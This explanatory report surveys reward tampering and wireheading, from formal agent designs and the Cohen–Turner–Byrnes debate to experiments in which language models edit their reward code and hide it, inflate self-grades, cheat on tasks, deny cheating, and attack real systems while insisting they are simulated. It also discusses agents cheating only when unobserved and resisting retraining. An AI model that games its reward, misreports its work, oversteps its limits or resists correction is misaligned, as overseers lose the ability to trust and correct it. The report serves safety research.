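The second agent judges the rock by the expert's answer, so it gains nothing from the fool's answer. The third treats feedback as evidence about a fixed fact, and it learns nothing from the fool because it knows he always gives the same answer. The fourth works out what feedback it would have received if it had behaved in some safe way, in this case by never visiting the fool.

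The second agent doesn't seek out the expert either, so its designers have to make good feedback much easier to come across than bad. The third needs its designers to supply an accurate account of how likely each piece of feedback is, including manipulated feedback, because it never observes what the user really wants and so can't learn this from experience. The fourth needs the same account and a policy that really is safe.

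Planning for later changes to the reward function protects a fixed function but works badly when people are still training it. In a variant where the expert and the fool chase the agent to give it feedback, the agent runs from both if it plans this way. After one of them catches it, it runs only from the other.

Honest feedback can still produce a bad reward function. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a learner that received 1,800 comparisons between pairs of attempts at a tomato-watering task. In many of them, the better attempt visited more tomato tiles. The learner learned to reward every entry into a tomato tile, although only the first visit waters the plant, so the agent stayed on one tile. None of the designs in the table would have prevented this, because nobody had tampered with anything.

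### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

An agent that judges the future by its present reward function still has reason to use the bucket or the photograph, because these falsify the function's input. Everitt and colleagues therefore propose applying the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world, much as Hibbard did.

The diagram still has arrows from the camera to the belief and from the belief to the reward, so it cannot rule out tampering on its own. Like Hibbard's, the argument depends on the agent giving no weight to a picture it knows it put there itself.

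Majha and colleagues doubted that this would be enough. They list six things that an agent built into its world might change: the reward signal, the reward function, the observation, the process that produces observations, the belief, and the process that updates beliefs. If the cleaning robot's reward depends on its memory of the floor, the robot could write "clean" into that memory. It could also replace its updating routine with one that records the floor as clean whatever the camera shows. They suggest that perfect reasoning from evidence would not remove the incentive, because the robot would be bypassing its reasoning.

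An algorithm in the 2021 revision addresses this worry, at least for an agent that plans. The agent scores an imagined future using the beliefs its current world model would form about it. If the robot considers overwriting its memory, its current model predicts a dirty floor and a false record, and the reward function scores the dirty floor rather than the false record. This applies the principle that protects the reward function to the beliefs the function uses.

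In the *AIXIjs* demonstration, stepping on one tile altered the reward. Majha and colleagues extended it to the first four kinds of interference, on grids 7 to 20 tiles wide. Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the tile, while less powerful ones sometimes failed to. The researchers did not simulate the two kinds that involve beliefs, so these experiments provide no evidence on whether rewarding beliefs works.

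Their list separates changing the reward function from changing the reward signal, which is what Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker did. The same design deals with both, because an agent that scores possible futures with its present reward function isn't trying to maximize the signal it receives.

Majha and colleagues also define wireheading broadly, as any action that affects something other than the state of the outside world. By this definition, a robot that wiped a smudge off its lens would be wireheading. They acknowledge that the definition may include desirable cases, such as an agent that improves how it gathers observations.

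### What the guarantees assume

The reward function's protection depends on the same assumptions as the realistic agent's. The function must score the rocks and diamonds themselves, not the reward the agent will receive later, and it must affect the world only through the agent's own actions. Belief-based reward, like Hibbard's design, also needs a model that can distinguish the photograph from a clean floor.

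The incentive results describe what an agent would gain, and Everitt and colleagues expect them to predict behaviour best as agents become more capable. Current agents' behaviour also depends on the training algorithm, the data and chance. An analysis of incentives alone would not have predicted that Metoyer's agents would neglect a task that would have earned them more than the reset did. A learner could also stumble on a way to tamper and repeat it because training reinforced it, even if a planner with the same reward function would have no reason to try it.

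### Where self-deception and self-limitation fit

Everitt and colleagues do not apply their categories to most of the ways agents deceive or limit themselves, so the classification below is this report's interpretation of their scheme.

| Manoeuvre | What the agent changes | Is it reward tampering? | What removes the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forging an observation | The input to the reward function | Yes, input tampering | Rewarding accurate beliefs |
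| Avoiding an observation | Which accurate information arrives | Borderline | Rewarding accurate beliefs about the whole task |
| Resetting a need | The recorded level of the need | Yes, input tampering | Tying the need to something besides the record |
| Lowering an expectation, ordinary reward | Its own later choices | No | There is no gain to remove |
| Lowering an expectation, reward for surprise | A number the reward function subtracts | Yes, input tampering | Judging later surprises by today's estimate |
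| Surrendering control | Its own later actions | No | None of these designs |

Avoiding an observation is a borderline case because everything the agent sees is true. In the diagram, the robot in the unused room uses the same path as the robot with the photograph, since both change the camera reading without changing the dirty floor. Rewarding beliefs about the whole floor stops both. The robot in the unused room would expect dirt to build up elsewhere, so it would earn 0.4 over the six steps instead of 6. If the observation an agent avoids is feedback, as when it runs from the expert, the agent is protecting its current reward function from correction. Preventing that requires one of the feedback designs.

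Rewarding beliefs would not have stopped Metoyer's agents from resetting their needs. Those needs were only numbers, and the reset really did set them to zero, so an agent with perfectly accurate beliefs would still have earned the reward. The designers would have to make each number measure something outside itself, such as the time since the agent last saw a new view. An animal's hunger already does this, because the body still needs food however full the animal feels.

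In an ordinary agent, the value estimate is neither part of the reward function nor an input to it. It affects reward only through the agent's later choices, so lowering it brings no gain and may lead to worse decisions. When designers reward surprise, however, the reward function subtracts the estimate, so the agent can gain by lowering it. The agent that expected a total of 10 gained 0.6 per step by cutting its estimate to 4. If it had to judge later surprises by the estimate it held when planning, each step would bring $1+0.9\times10-10=0$, and it would gain nothing by planning the cut. It could still revise the estimate as it learned.

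Surrendering control doesn't fit the scheme, since the simpleton gambit leaves the reward function and its inputs intact. An agent that plans for later changes in its own behaviour will at least take the loss of control into account, as Rainbow did when it used Sarsa and avoided the whisky. But it will still accept any offer worth more than the choices it gives up.

In the original whisky test, refusing the drink also earned more reward. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses a version in which the hidden score leaves out the 5 points for drinking, and the agent isn't told what the drink will do to it. This version treats the bonus as a mistake in the reward. If designers want an agent to keep control of its actions even when giving up control would earn more reward, they have to make the reward function score whether it keeps control.

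## Whether an agent trained by reward comes to want reward

The agents in the formal models pursue reward because their designers defined them that way. In training, by contrast, an algorithm uses reward to adjust the agent's network, and nobody specifies what the adjusted agent will try to achieve. A cleaning robot trained on its camera reading might end up wanting a high reading, a clean floor, or something else that accompanied both in training. Researchers disagree about which to expect, and so about whether the robot would ever use the photograph.

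### Six assumptions that lead to tampering

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would tamper with its input. They imagine a magic box that correctly displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. In an interview with Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two explanations the agent might consider. On the "distal" model, reward is the number on the box. On the "proximal" model, it is the number the camera records. Both models fit every reward the agent has received, as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera.

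The agent can find out which model is right by holding up a piece of paper with a 1 on it to the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the agent receives 1, the distal model, which predicts the number on the box, is wrong. The test can never favour the distal model, because the reward arrives through the camera, so even a box that perfectly measured how good the world is would not protect the designers.

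Cohen defends the argument's six assumptions in a companion essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022):

1. An advanced agent forms hypotheses about its surroundings at least as well as a person does. To outdo a human therapist, for example, it would have to guess what was causing a patient's depression.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
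3. It does not start with a strong bias against the proximal model.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out a feat, an agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve it.
6. An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at any game that it is possible to win.

A test is worth more to an agent the longer it expects to keep collecting reward. Suppose the cleaning robot earns 0.9 per step by cleaning. The photograph would earn 1 per step if the camera reading counts (the proximal model), and nothing if the floor itself counts. The robot can find out which is true by trying the photograph for one step. If it doesn't discount future reward and has five steps left, the trial is worthwhile only if it thinks the proximal model has more than a 64 per cent chance of being right. With 1,000 steps left, a chance of 0.9 per cent is enough. One of the remedies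 Cohen favours is therefore an agent that cares only about its reward over a short period, such as the next hour.

Once a long-term planner had confirmed the proximal model, it would try to prevent any interference with the number its camera recorded. Raising its chance of keeping full reward from 99.9999 to 99.99999 per cent would still be an improvement, so Cohen expects it to defend itself against comets as well as people who might switch it off. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker guarded its code for the same reason. The last two assumptions imply that people would lose a conflict with the planner.

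Cohen acknowledges that the assumption about bias fails for a program that has only seen chess. A world consisting of a chessboard is much simpler to describe than a planet with a computer that simulates chess, so the program would hardly consider that its reward might come from the computer's memory. But an agent that works in the real world already has to understand cameras and computers, so the proximal model adds little to what it knows.

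Designers might try to create the missing bias by holding paper in front of the camera during training and pressing a button to mark those readings as false. The agent could then conclude that reward is whatever the camera reads unless somebody presses the button. Cohen thinks enough such complications might make the proximal model too complex for the agent to consider, and would like researchers to look into it.

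An agent that infers its goals from people's behaviour faces a similar ambiguity. It receives a record of people's actions through some machine, and those actions reliably cause human-looking entries to appear in the record. The agent might conclude that people acted in order to produce these entries, and take over the machine to produce more of them.

The argument covers only agents capable enough to take over the world. If developers aren't trying to avoid its assumptions, Cohen sees at most a 10 per cent chance that every such agent will violate at least one of them. That figure is a judgement, and he meant it to be optimistic.

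### Reward as a shaper of habits

Cohen's agent looks for the source of its reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that training by reward need not produce an agent that does this. He wrote mainly about algorithms like PPO, which Metoyer used. In these algorithms, reward arrives after the agent has acted, and the algorithm makes whatever computation led to the action more likely in similar situations.

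Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at those moments, so training strengthens its tendency to carry rubbish to the bin. If the robot later works out that the button produces reward, that knowledge alone gives it no reason to press the button, because training has never strengthened a tendency to seek reward itself.

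One objection is that training selects agents that collect a lot of reward, and an agent that wants reward should collect the most. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for wanting anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent is rewarded for reaching the only red object in a room, training favours an agent that seeks red objects as much as one that seeks reward. He also points to evolution, which selected people for having descendants without making descendants their main aim.

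Cohen thinks evolution is a poor guide because it is so slow and selects traits only in the world as it is. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for evolution to have shaped people's attitude to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could generate situations in which reward does not coincide with the things that usually accompany it, and train the agent on those too.

Cohen's main reply, however, is about tasks where the agent has to discover the goal. A chess program can do very well by wanting to win at chess. But suppose an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to watch the score, form theories about what raises it and act on the best one. Cohen regards this as deliberately pursuing reward. He argues that an agent that had learned to do this in games would try it elsewhere and find that it worked there too.

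The example shows that a capable agent must sometimes use a score as evidence about what to do. It is weaker evidence that the agent would care about the score more than anything else. People often learn new games from the score, and few want to tamper with it. Cohen answers that people have innate drives as well as learned ones. For example, many remember being attracted to others before they had any romantic experience that could have rewarded the attraction. If evolution supplied some of people's aims directly, we can infer little from their reluctance to wirehead about a machine whose aims all come from reward. This is a good objection to using people as evidence, but it doesn't address Turner's account of the rubbish robot.

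The two positions are closer than they sound. Cohen says that an agent that "just wants to win at chess" and one that is certain its reward comes from winning are the same agent described in two ways. He doubts that training will leave advanced agents so certain. An agent that has always found a star at the right-hand edge of the screen might be seeking the star or the edge. When the star moves, a capable agent should try one of them and use the reward to correct itself. This argument works only if the agent still receives reward after training, which many deployed systems do not.

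Turner has since withdrawn one of his arguments. In 2022 he thought an agent would learn other aims first, because early in training it would have no concept of reward for the algorithm to strengthen. In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* (2025), he accepts that language models learn about reward from text before reward training begins. He now thinks it more likely that this training could produce a reward-seeker, though he still expects that it won't do so by itself.

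### Refusing reward to keep one's aims

If Turner is right, an agent may turn down reward because it understands what reward does. Suppose the rubbish robot has 100 rooms left to clear. It foresees that pressing its own button would reward the decision to press, so it would press more often and eventually stop collecting rubbish. What it wants now is clear rooms, and it expects to clear all 100 if it leaves the button alone but perhaps only one or two if it presses. It therefore leaves the button alone, however much reward pressing would give, much as a person might refuse a drug because she expects it to make her stop caring about her friends.

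This self-limitation works against tampering. An agent that starves itself before a meal gives up reward to get more of it later, whereas the rubbish robot may never get back the reward it turns down, but it gets more rubbish into bins. The realistic chess agent reasoned the same way when it declined to replace its utility function, except that its designers had written that function and the robot's aims came from training.

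Brian Tomasik (2014), an essayist on the ethics of suffering, had already suggested that wireheading might be uncommon because most agents are either too simple to know how to do it or clever enough not to want to. He imagines a parent whose utility is her own happiness plus half the happiness of each child. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an experience machine would raise her happiness from 5 to 10, but her two children, left without her, would each fall from 8 to 2. Her own gain would add 5 to her utility and her children's losses would subtract 6, so she refuses to enter. Once inside, she would believe her children were happy and score the same outcome much higher. Tomasik suspects that the agents that wirehead are roughly those that, like the hedonistic chess agent, judge an action by the beliefs and values they would have after it.

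Tomasik's clever agent already has goals about the outside world, though, and Cohen doubts that training will produce such goals. There is also a gap between Tomasik's two groups, because an agent may be able to use a trick without foreseeing what it will do to its aims. This was true of the programs that learned to stand under the bucket in Leike and colleagues' tomato test. Tomasik allows for accidents like this, such as a light-seeking robot that presses itself against a bulb forever. He also says that he has heard of real programs that wireheaded, and that he isn't sure of his conclusion. Turner advises keeping the button away from the agent until it can model the effects of pressing it.

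A refusal to tamper with reward is also hard to interpret. One commenter on Turner's 2025 post suspects that people avoid drugs largely because drugs are a bad way to get reward in the long run, and that many would try wireheading if it were reliable. Turner thinks most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. Similarly, a robot might leave its button alone because it cares about rubbish, or because it expects somebody to punish it for pressing the button.

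A robot that refused the button might still resist correction. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the argument, pointed out that the robot would probably still want control of the button so that nobody could use it to change its values. Cohen's agent would seize the button to secure its reward, and Turner's would do so to prevent unwanted reward. Either way, the owners would lose their means of training the agent.

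### Planners that learn what to want

Turner's critics object that he was discussing a narrow class of algorithms. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?* relays the writer Gwern's view that a broad range of learning algorithms do pursue reward. Agents that plan ahead with a learned model of the world are an important test, because planning would let an agent discover a trick without first trying it.

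Steven Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), divides an agent trained by reward into two parts. A planner picks whichever plan it finds most desirable. A much simpler process compares the planner's desires with the rewards that arrive and adjusts the desires to match. If the planner gives an outcome 10 points of desire and the reward turns out to be −5, this process makes something about that outcome less desirable. The whole system tends towards reward, but the planner pursues whatever it has learned to want so far.

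The planner could come to want reward itself if it was thinking about reward when the demon made an edit. Byrnes gives two reasons why this might be rare. First, the demon may mostly credit things that come slightly before an unexpected reward, which would exclude the reward signal. Second, once something predicts a reward well, things that are later found to predict it tend not to get credit. For example, a child learns that sweets predict a certain reward, and years later she learns that certain signals in her brain predict it too. Because the sweets already predict the reward, the prediction error is about zero, and the demon has no discrepancy to correct by making the signals desirable. Byrnes therefore expects at most a weak preference for more reward when other things are equal.

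For the cleaning robot, the first good predictor of reward might be a clean floor or a clean-looking picture. A robot that had learned to want the picture would also want the photograph, even if it did not want reward.

In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes considers an agent whose only reward comes from a button on a wall. He compares the button to an addictive drug and expects the agent to want somebody to press it. He thinks it might not want to open the wall and short the wire behind the button, even if it knew that this would produce the same reward. His reason is that the agent would value the button itself, and would have to break it to get at the wire.

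A commenter found this "awfully delicate" because designers would have to make the agent care about exactly the right step in the causal chain. An agent that is a little too simple would be satisfied with a video of the button, and one that is a little too clever would notice the wire. Byrnes answers that the video would stop appealing to the agent as soon as it failed to bring reward. He also argues that the agent would judge a plan to short the wire by the desires it already has, and that understanding how a drug works doesn't make a person an addict. He agrees that an agent that did short the wire would want to do so again.

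Byrnes's account also gives the planner a reason to interfere with training. If the planner knows that the demon can edit its desires, it will by default try to sabotage the demon, because its current desires are more likely to be fulfilled if they don't change. Byrnes hopes that designers could lead the planner to approve of the edits, but he thinks this would require such precise rewards that the designers would first need tools for reading the planner's model of the world.

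### Rewards that see only behaviour

An agent that doesn't want reward for its own sake might still deceive the people who provide it. In *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes considers reward functions that depend only on an agent's visible behavior and the state of the world, as almost all reward functions do. Such a function can penalize cheating only when somebody detects it.

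An example with invented numbers shows what this could teach the cleaning robot. Suppose using the photograph adds 0.1 to its reward when nobody notices and subtracts 10 when somebody does, and that people check half the time. On average, the robot loses about 5 per opportunity if it always uses the photograph, gains nothing if it never does, and gains 0.05 if it does so only when nobody is checking. If it can tell when people are checking, training favours cheating only when they aren't.

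Designers could set traps by staging opportunities to cheat and punishing the robot when it takes them. Byrnes replies that a prisoner caught escaping several times still wants to escape, but learns which attempts fail and leaves if the guards disappear. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has proposed reward functions that become more capable alongside the agent. Byrnes grants that these might stop an agent from gradually becoming more deceptive, but expects them to miss some cheating too.

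The argument depends on some cheating going undetected. If the robot has never got away with cheating, its experience of reward gives it no reason to prefer cheating in private to not cheating at all. Byrnes thinks perfect detection is impossible, but how much undetected cheating it takes to produce a lasting preference is an empirical question. He says his argument fits today's language models poorly because they owe most of their ability to imitating text, and he expects it to fit better as reinforcement learning contributes more.

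He contrasts these reward functions with people's social instincts, which he believes respond to thoughts as well as behaviour. If a robot's reward function took its plans as input, the robot could in principle lose reward for intending to use the photograph.

### What each side expects when a trick appears

The four accounts make different predictions about an agent that understands how to falsify its input but has never done it. Their predictions differ much less for an agent that has already done it and received the reward.

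| | Knows the trick, has never used it | Has used it and received the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | An advanced agent tests it if the test is cheap | Keeps using it and protects it |
| Turner | A reflective agent usually declines, to keep its present aims | Training makes it more likely to use it again |
| Byrnes | Depends on what it has learned to want | Wants to use it again |
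| Tomasik | Declines if its goals concern the world | A simple agent may get stuck using it |

The experiments with buckets and reset actions therefore cannot settle the dispute. Those agents came across the trick through their own actions, and the algorithm then rewarded them for it, which on any of these accounts should make them do it again. A better test needs an agent that knows about the trick before trying it, as a language model can from reading. Turner has said he would be proved wrong if ordinary training, without instructions to maximize reward, produced a system that chose getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward more than 70 per cent of the time, in varied settings. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself.

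A system could fall short of this demanding standard and still be dangerous. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a wider range of motives. An AI might want training to reinforce each of its actions, or want people to deploy it regardless of how much reward it gets. Some of Turner's commenters doubt that the difference matters much in practice, because an agent that wants only to satisfy the test will also tamper with it.

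The newest evidence partly favours the view that training can make agents care about what earns reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that, as reinforcement learning went on, one language model sided increasingly with whatever it believed its grader rewarded. Their measure doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. Cohen's agent would be the first kind. A model of the second kind might please its grader so that training leaves its values alone, much as Turner's robot protects its values by refusing the button.

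## What language models do when they can influence their own reward

Language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, can learn how to tamper with their reward by reading about it, before they have tried it. Developers have also given them new opportunities to tamper, such as access to code and the job of grading their own work.

### From flattery to editing the reward code

In an early experiment, described in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), Carson Denison and colleagues trained a model on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. In the first, it could earn reward by echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. Finally, they gave the model a task it had never been trained on, in which it could edit a version of its own code to increase its reward.

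The model changed its reward function in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730, and hid the change seven times. A model trained only to be helpful made no attempt in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate it would have made about 137, so chance does not explain the difference. Editing the code is reward-function tampering. The first model had practised falsifying a record, but nobody had rewarded it for editing the code.

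The researchers then tried to train the model to stop tampering. Training it to be helpful, honest and harmless made no significant difference. Training it to stop flattering users reduced the tampering substantially but didn't eliminate it. The set-up made tampering unusually likely, because the researchers had rewarded dishonesty in the earlier tasks, told the model it was in training, and given it a private space to plan. The experiment shows that a model can move from mild cheating to tampering, but it doesn't estimate how often an ordinary model would do so.

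In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported wider effects. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that training on overt reward hacking makes models misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training, as they come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

This change also shows up on the measure Højmark and colleagues used to show one model increasingly favouring what its grader rewards. They train two copies of a model on invented documents that give opposite accounts of what the grader rewards, then compare how the copies behave. Behaviour shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points in the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and by 86 points in versions trained to cheat on tests. Developers can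 partly prevent such effects by telling the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable, a method called "inoculation prompting", but it can still leave unwanted habits.

### How often current models cheat

Most cheating on tasks doesn't involve tampering with reward, so the rate of cheating is a poor guide to the rate of tampering. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the tracker counts tampering with the scorer as cheating, but also counts reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary. For example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using, which interfered with that team's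 work but not with the agent's own reward.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise (the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent), so the order of the best models is uncertain. But the gap between them and the worst is far too large to be due to sampling error.

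*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in a test by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) cheated on cybersecurity tasks. UK AISI counts a model as cheating if it goes outside the scope of the task or breaks an explicit rule. It treats its counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases.

Models also cheat more often after seeing another agent's cheat accepted. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. The effect carried over to a new problem, where the cheating rate was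 70 per cent among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent among those that had seen an empty record.

Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", so acceptance can't fully explain the copying, though some agents may have taken it as a sign that the shortcut was allowed. The example itself evidently influences agents, even when they have received no reward for following it.

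### Models that mark their own work

A more direct test of tampering lets a model set its own reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, David Africa and Hans Ethan Ting first prove when an agent does best by controlling its reward channel. Rewards run from 0 to 1, and the proof needs three conditions:

- One action always makes the observed reward 1, whatever the true state of the world.
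- Honest work brings an expected reward of at most $r_{\text{task}}$ per step, which is less than 1.
- The agent can take the manipulating action at any time.

An agent that always manipulates collects $1/(1-\gamma)$, the most that any agent could get. If it works honestly for one step and then manipulates for ever, it collects at most $r_{\text{task}}+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least

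$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\left(r_{\text{task}}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)=1-r_{\text{task}},$$

which is above zero for every discount factor. If honest work earns 0.6 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, for instance, constant manipulation is worth 10 and a single honest step lowers this to 9.6.

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker was guaranteed to gain from using its delusion box only if it was fairly sure the box existed. The result here needs no such threshold because its conditions ensure that the trick works, lasts, and requires the agent to give up nothing. Most of the result follows from these conditions. A model that grades itself meets them almost exactly, since it can write the top grade after any answer. But the proof only describes which behavior would earn the most reward, and Metoyer's agents showed that training doesn't always produce that behavior.

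Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, in three versions of an experiment. In the control version, the reward was an outside score for the answer. In the "honest" version, the model also graded its own answer, but this grade did not affect the reward. In the "selfgrade" version, the model's own grade was the reward. The models had to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples.

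In the selfgrade version, where Llama's grades set its reward, its reward on summaries rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the control version, both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews in the selfgrade version. In the honest version, where the reward ignored the grades, inflation was about 0.55 on summaries and near zero or negative on the other two tasks. The honest and selfgrade versions used the same instructions, so the extra inflation came from letting the grade control the reward.

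Some of the remaining 0.55 is probably overconfidence. Nothing in the honest version rewarded accurate grades, so training would not have corrected a model that started out too generous. But some of the gap may come from ROUGE, the outside score for summaries, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score low, so a grade well above the ROUGE score isn't always a mistake. The overconfidence disappeared on the film reviews and the arithmetic, which had clear right answers.

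Llama had low accuracy in the selfgrade version, where its reward depended only on the grade it gave itself. Unlike Metoyer's agents, it neglected a task that no longer earned it any reward. Mistral still got about 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward, but a simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do the arithmetic and nothing in training discouraged it from doing so.

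Separating grades from reward removed these models' incentive to inflate their grades, as the theory predicts. Africa and Ting warn that a model that better understands its situation might still inflate its grades, because good grades could persuade people to deploy it.

### False reports and false beliefs

An inflated grade is input tampering because it falsifies the information the reward function uses. It is self-deception only if the model's own estimate of its work also becomes less accurate, and the model may just have learned to write a high number without changing that estimate.

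A follow-up test could help show whether a model believes the high grade it gives itself or is misreporting. Suppose a model grades its summary 1.0 and then gets a chance to revise it without penalty. If it believed the grade, it would have no reason to change anything. If it rewrote the summary, or graded the same text 0.3 once the grade no longer affected its reward, the first grade was a false report. Africa and Ting did not run this kind of test. Their training reinforced whatever led to a high grade, and the easiest behavior to learn is giving every answer the top grade, which requires no change in belief.

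Denials are just as ambiguous. Constantin reports that most of the models in the British test would not admit to cheating when asked, but a model might deny it to hide what it did or because it doesn't regard its action as cheating.

Measuring a model's internal activity can help, because what the model writes may be less accurate than the information it holds. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied three families of open models in games where players lack some information. The models' internal representations of the hidden parts of the game were substantially more accurate than their verbal reports, but still unreliable. The representations became less accurate when a conclusion took several steps of reasoning, and drifted away from consistent probabilities over long games.

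### Reasoning that defends what training rewarded

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning might reveal a distorted belief as it forms. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) looked for motivated reasoning, in which the reasoner already has a conclusion in mind and emphasizes whatever supports it.

Howe and Carroll trained Llama 3 8B to reason before answering, in five settings. In one, they rewarded answers that complied with harmful requests. In the other four, they rewarded a consistent preference for risky options, safe options, immediate benefits or delayed benefits. In each of ten training rounds, the model wrote 16 answers to every question, and the training algorithm used the best and the worst to update the model. They then gave the trained models written principles that called for the opposite behaviour.

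As training went on, the models followed these principles less and twisted them more. For example, a model that had learned to prefer immediate benefits was given principles that favoured the greatest long-term benefit. It still chose the immediate option and dismissed the later one with the remark "I may not even need it in a year". Models trained towards either caution or risk also argued for the option that matched their training, regardless of its merits, when the principles required the opposite.

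A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). To check these scores, a person also scored 50 examples from one setting. The two scores matched exactly in 27 cases and were within a point of each other in 46, although in one case they were at opposite ends of the scale. This is good agreement, but the human scorer was one of the researchers. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, so they could not estimate how much the results would vary between runs.

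The instructions may have encouraged some of the rationalising. In the four settings about risk and timing, the model had to say which answer it thought was right before working through the principles. When Howe and Carroll told it to follow the principles directly, it complied more often. Even then, compliance fell and motivated reasoning rose during training in most settings, though less smoothly.

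Motivated reasoning is different from unfaithful reasoning, in which the text misrepresents how the model reached its answer. A model could faithfully record reasoning that was slanted from the start, which would be close to self-deception. But the same text could come from a model whose training had already fixed the answer and that was only writing plausible arguments before giving it. The judge saw only the text, so its scores can't distinguish these cases. The effect on an observer may be the same in both, since the reasoning sometimes persuaded a smaller model to approve answers that broke the principles.

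The distortion also arose differently from the self-deception in the formal models, where an agent falsifies its estimates because this brings more reward. Here the reward during training depended on the answer and on correct formatting, and the conflicting principles appeared only after training, so the models were never rewarded for misreading them. The motivated reasoning was a side effect of rewarding the answers, which suggests that training could distort a model's reasoning even if no designer rewarded a false belief.

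### Mistaking the real internet for a simulation

A more serious case arose in 2026, when Anthropic tested its models' hacking skills. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and several attacked other organisations' real systems. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, found a lot of evidence that it was on the real internet but kept writing that its surroundings were simulated.

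Anthropic's researchers showed each piece of this evidence on its own to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real only 1 per cent of the time and had attributed it to the simulation 72 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, it did not address whether the evidence was real.

These figures exaggerate the bias somewhat. The researchers asked the copies directly whether each item was real, but nobody asked the model during the run. The model's instructions also gave it good reason to expect a simulation. Suppose it initially saw a 1 per cent chance that the internet was real, and each independent clue was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The chance would be only 2 per cent after one clue but 91 per cent after ten, so a fair reasoner could explain away the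 first few clues but not a long series of them.

Some of the model's assurances probably misreported its beliefs, since its answers varied with who it was told would read them. When researchers interrupted reruns of the episode to ask about real-world harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13 per cent of its answers. This rose to 27 per cent when they described the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

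The model's stated belief also had little effect on its actions. At one point in the run, adding evidence that the internet was real made the model say so about 88 per cent of the time, up from about 11, but it still acted outside the exercise about 45 per cent of the time, as before. It abandoned its original plan only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet.

In another of the incidents, an unreleased research model's behaviour depended more on what it believed. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and wrongly decided that it was a replica. It counted 31 per cent of the evidence as signs of a real system, whereas a fresh copy of the model counted 66 per cent. The model stopped its attack in every rerun where the researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that its surroundings were real, and in none where the sentence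 said they were simulated.

The false belief therefore allowed the research model to carry on, and the pressure to finish seems to have helped produce that belief. In another set of reruns, which resumed from the moment the model lost its assigned target, the instructions let it end the exercise without a penalty if its environment had failed. It ended the exercise every time. When the researchers asked whether its reasoning had been biased, it always reported at least some bias. This is better evidence of self-deception than an inflated grade, because the model acted on the false belief it had reasoned its way into.

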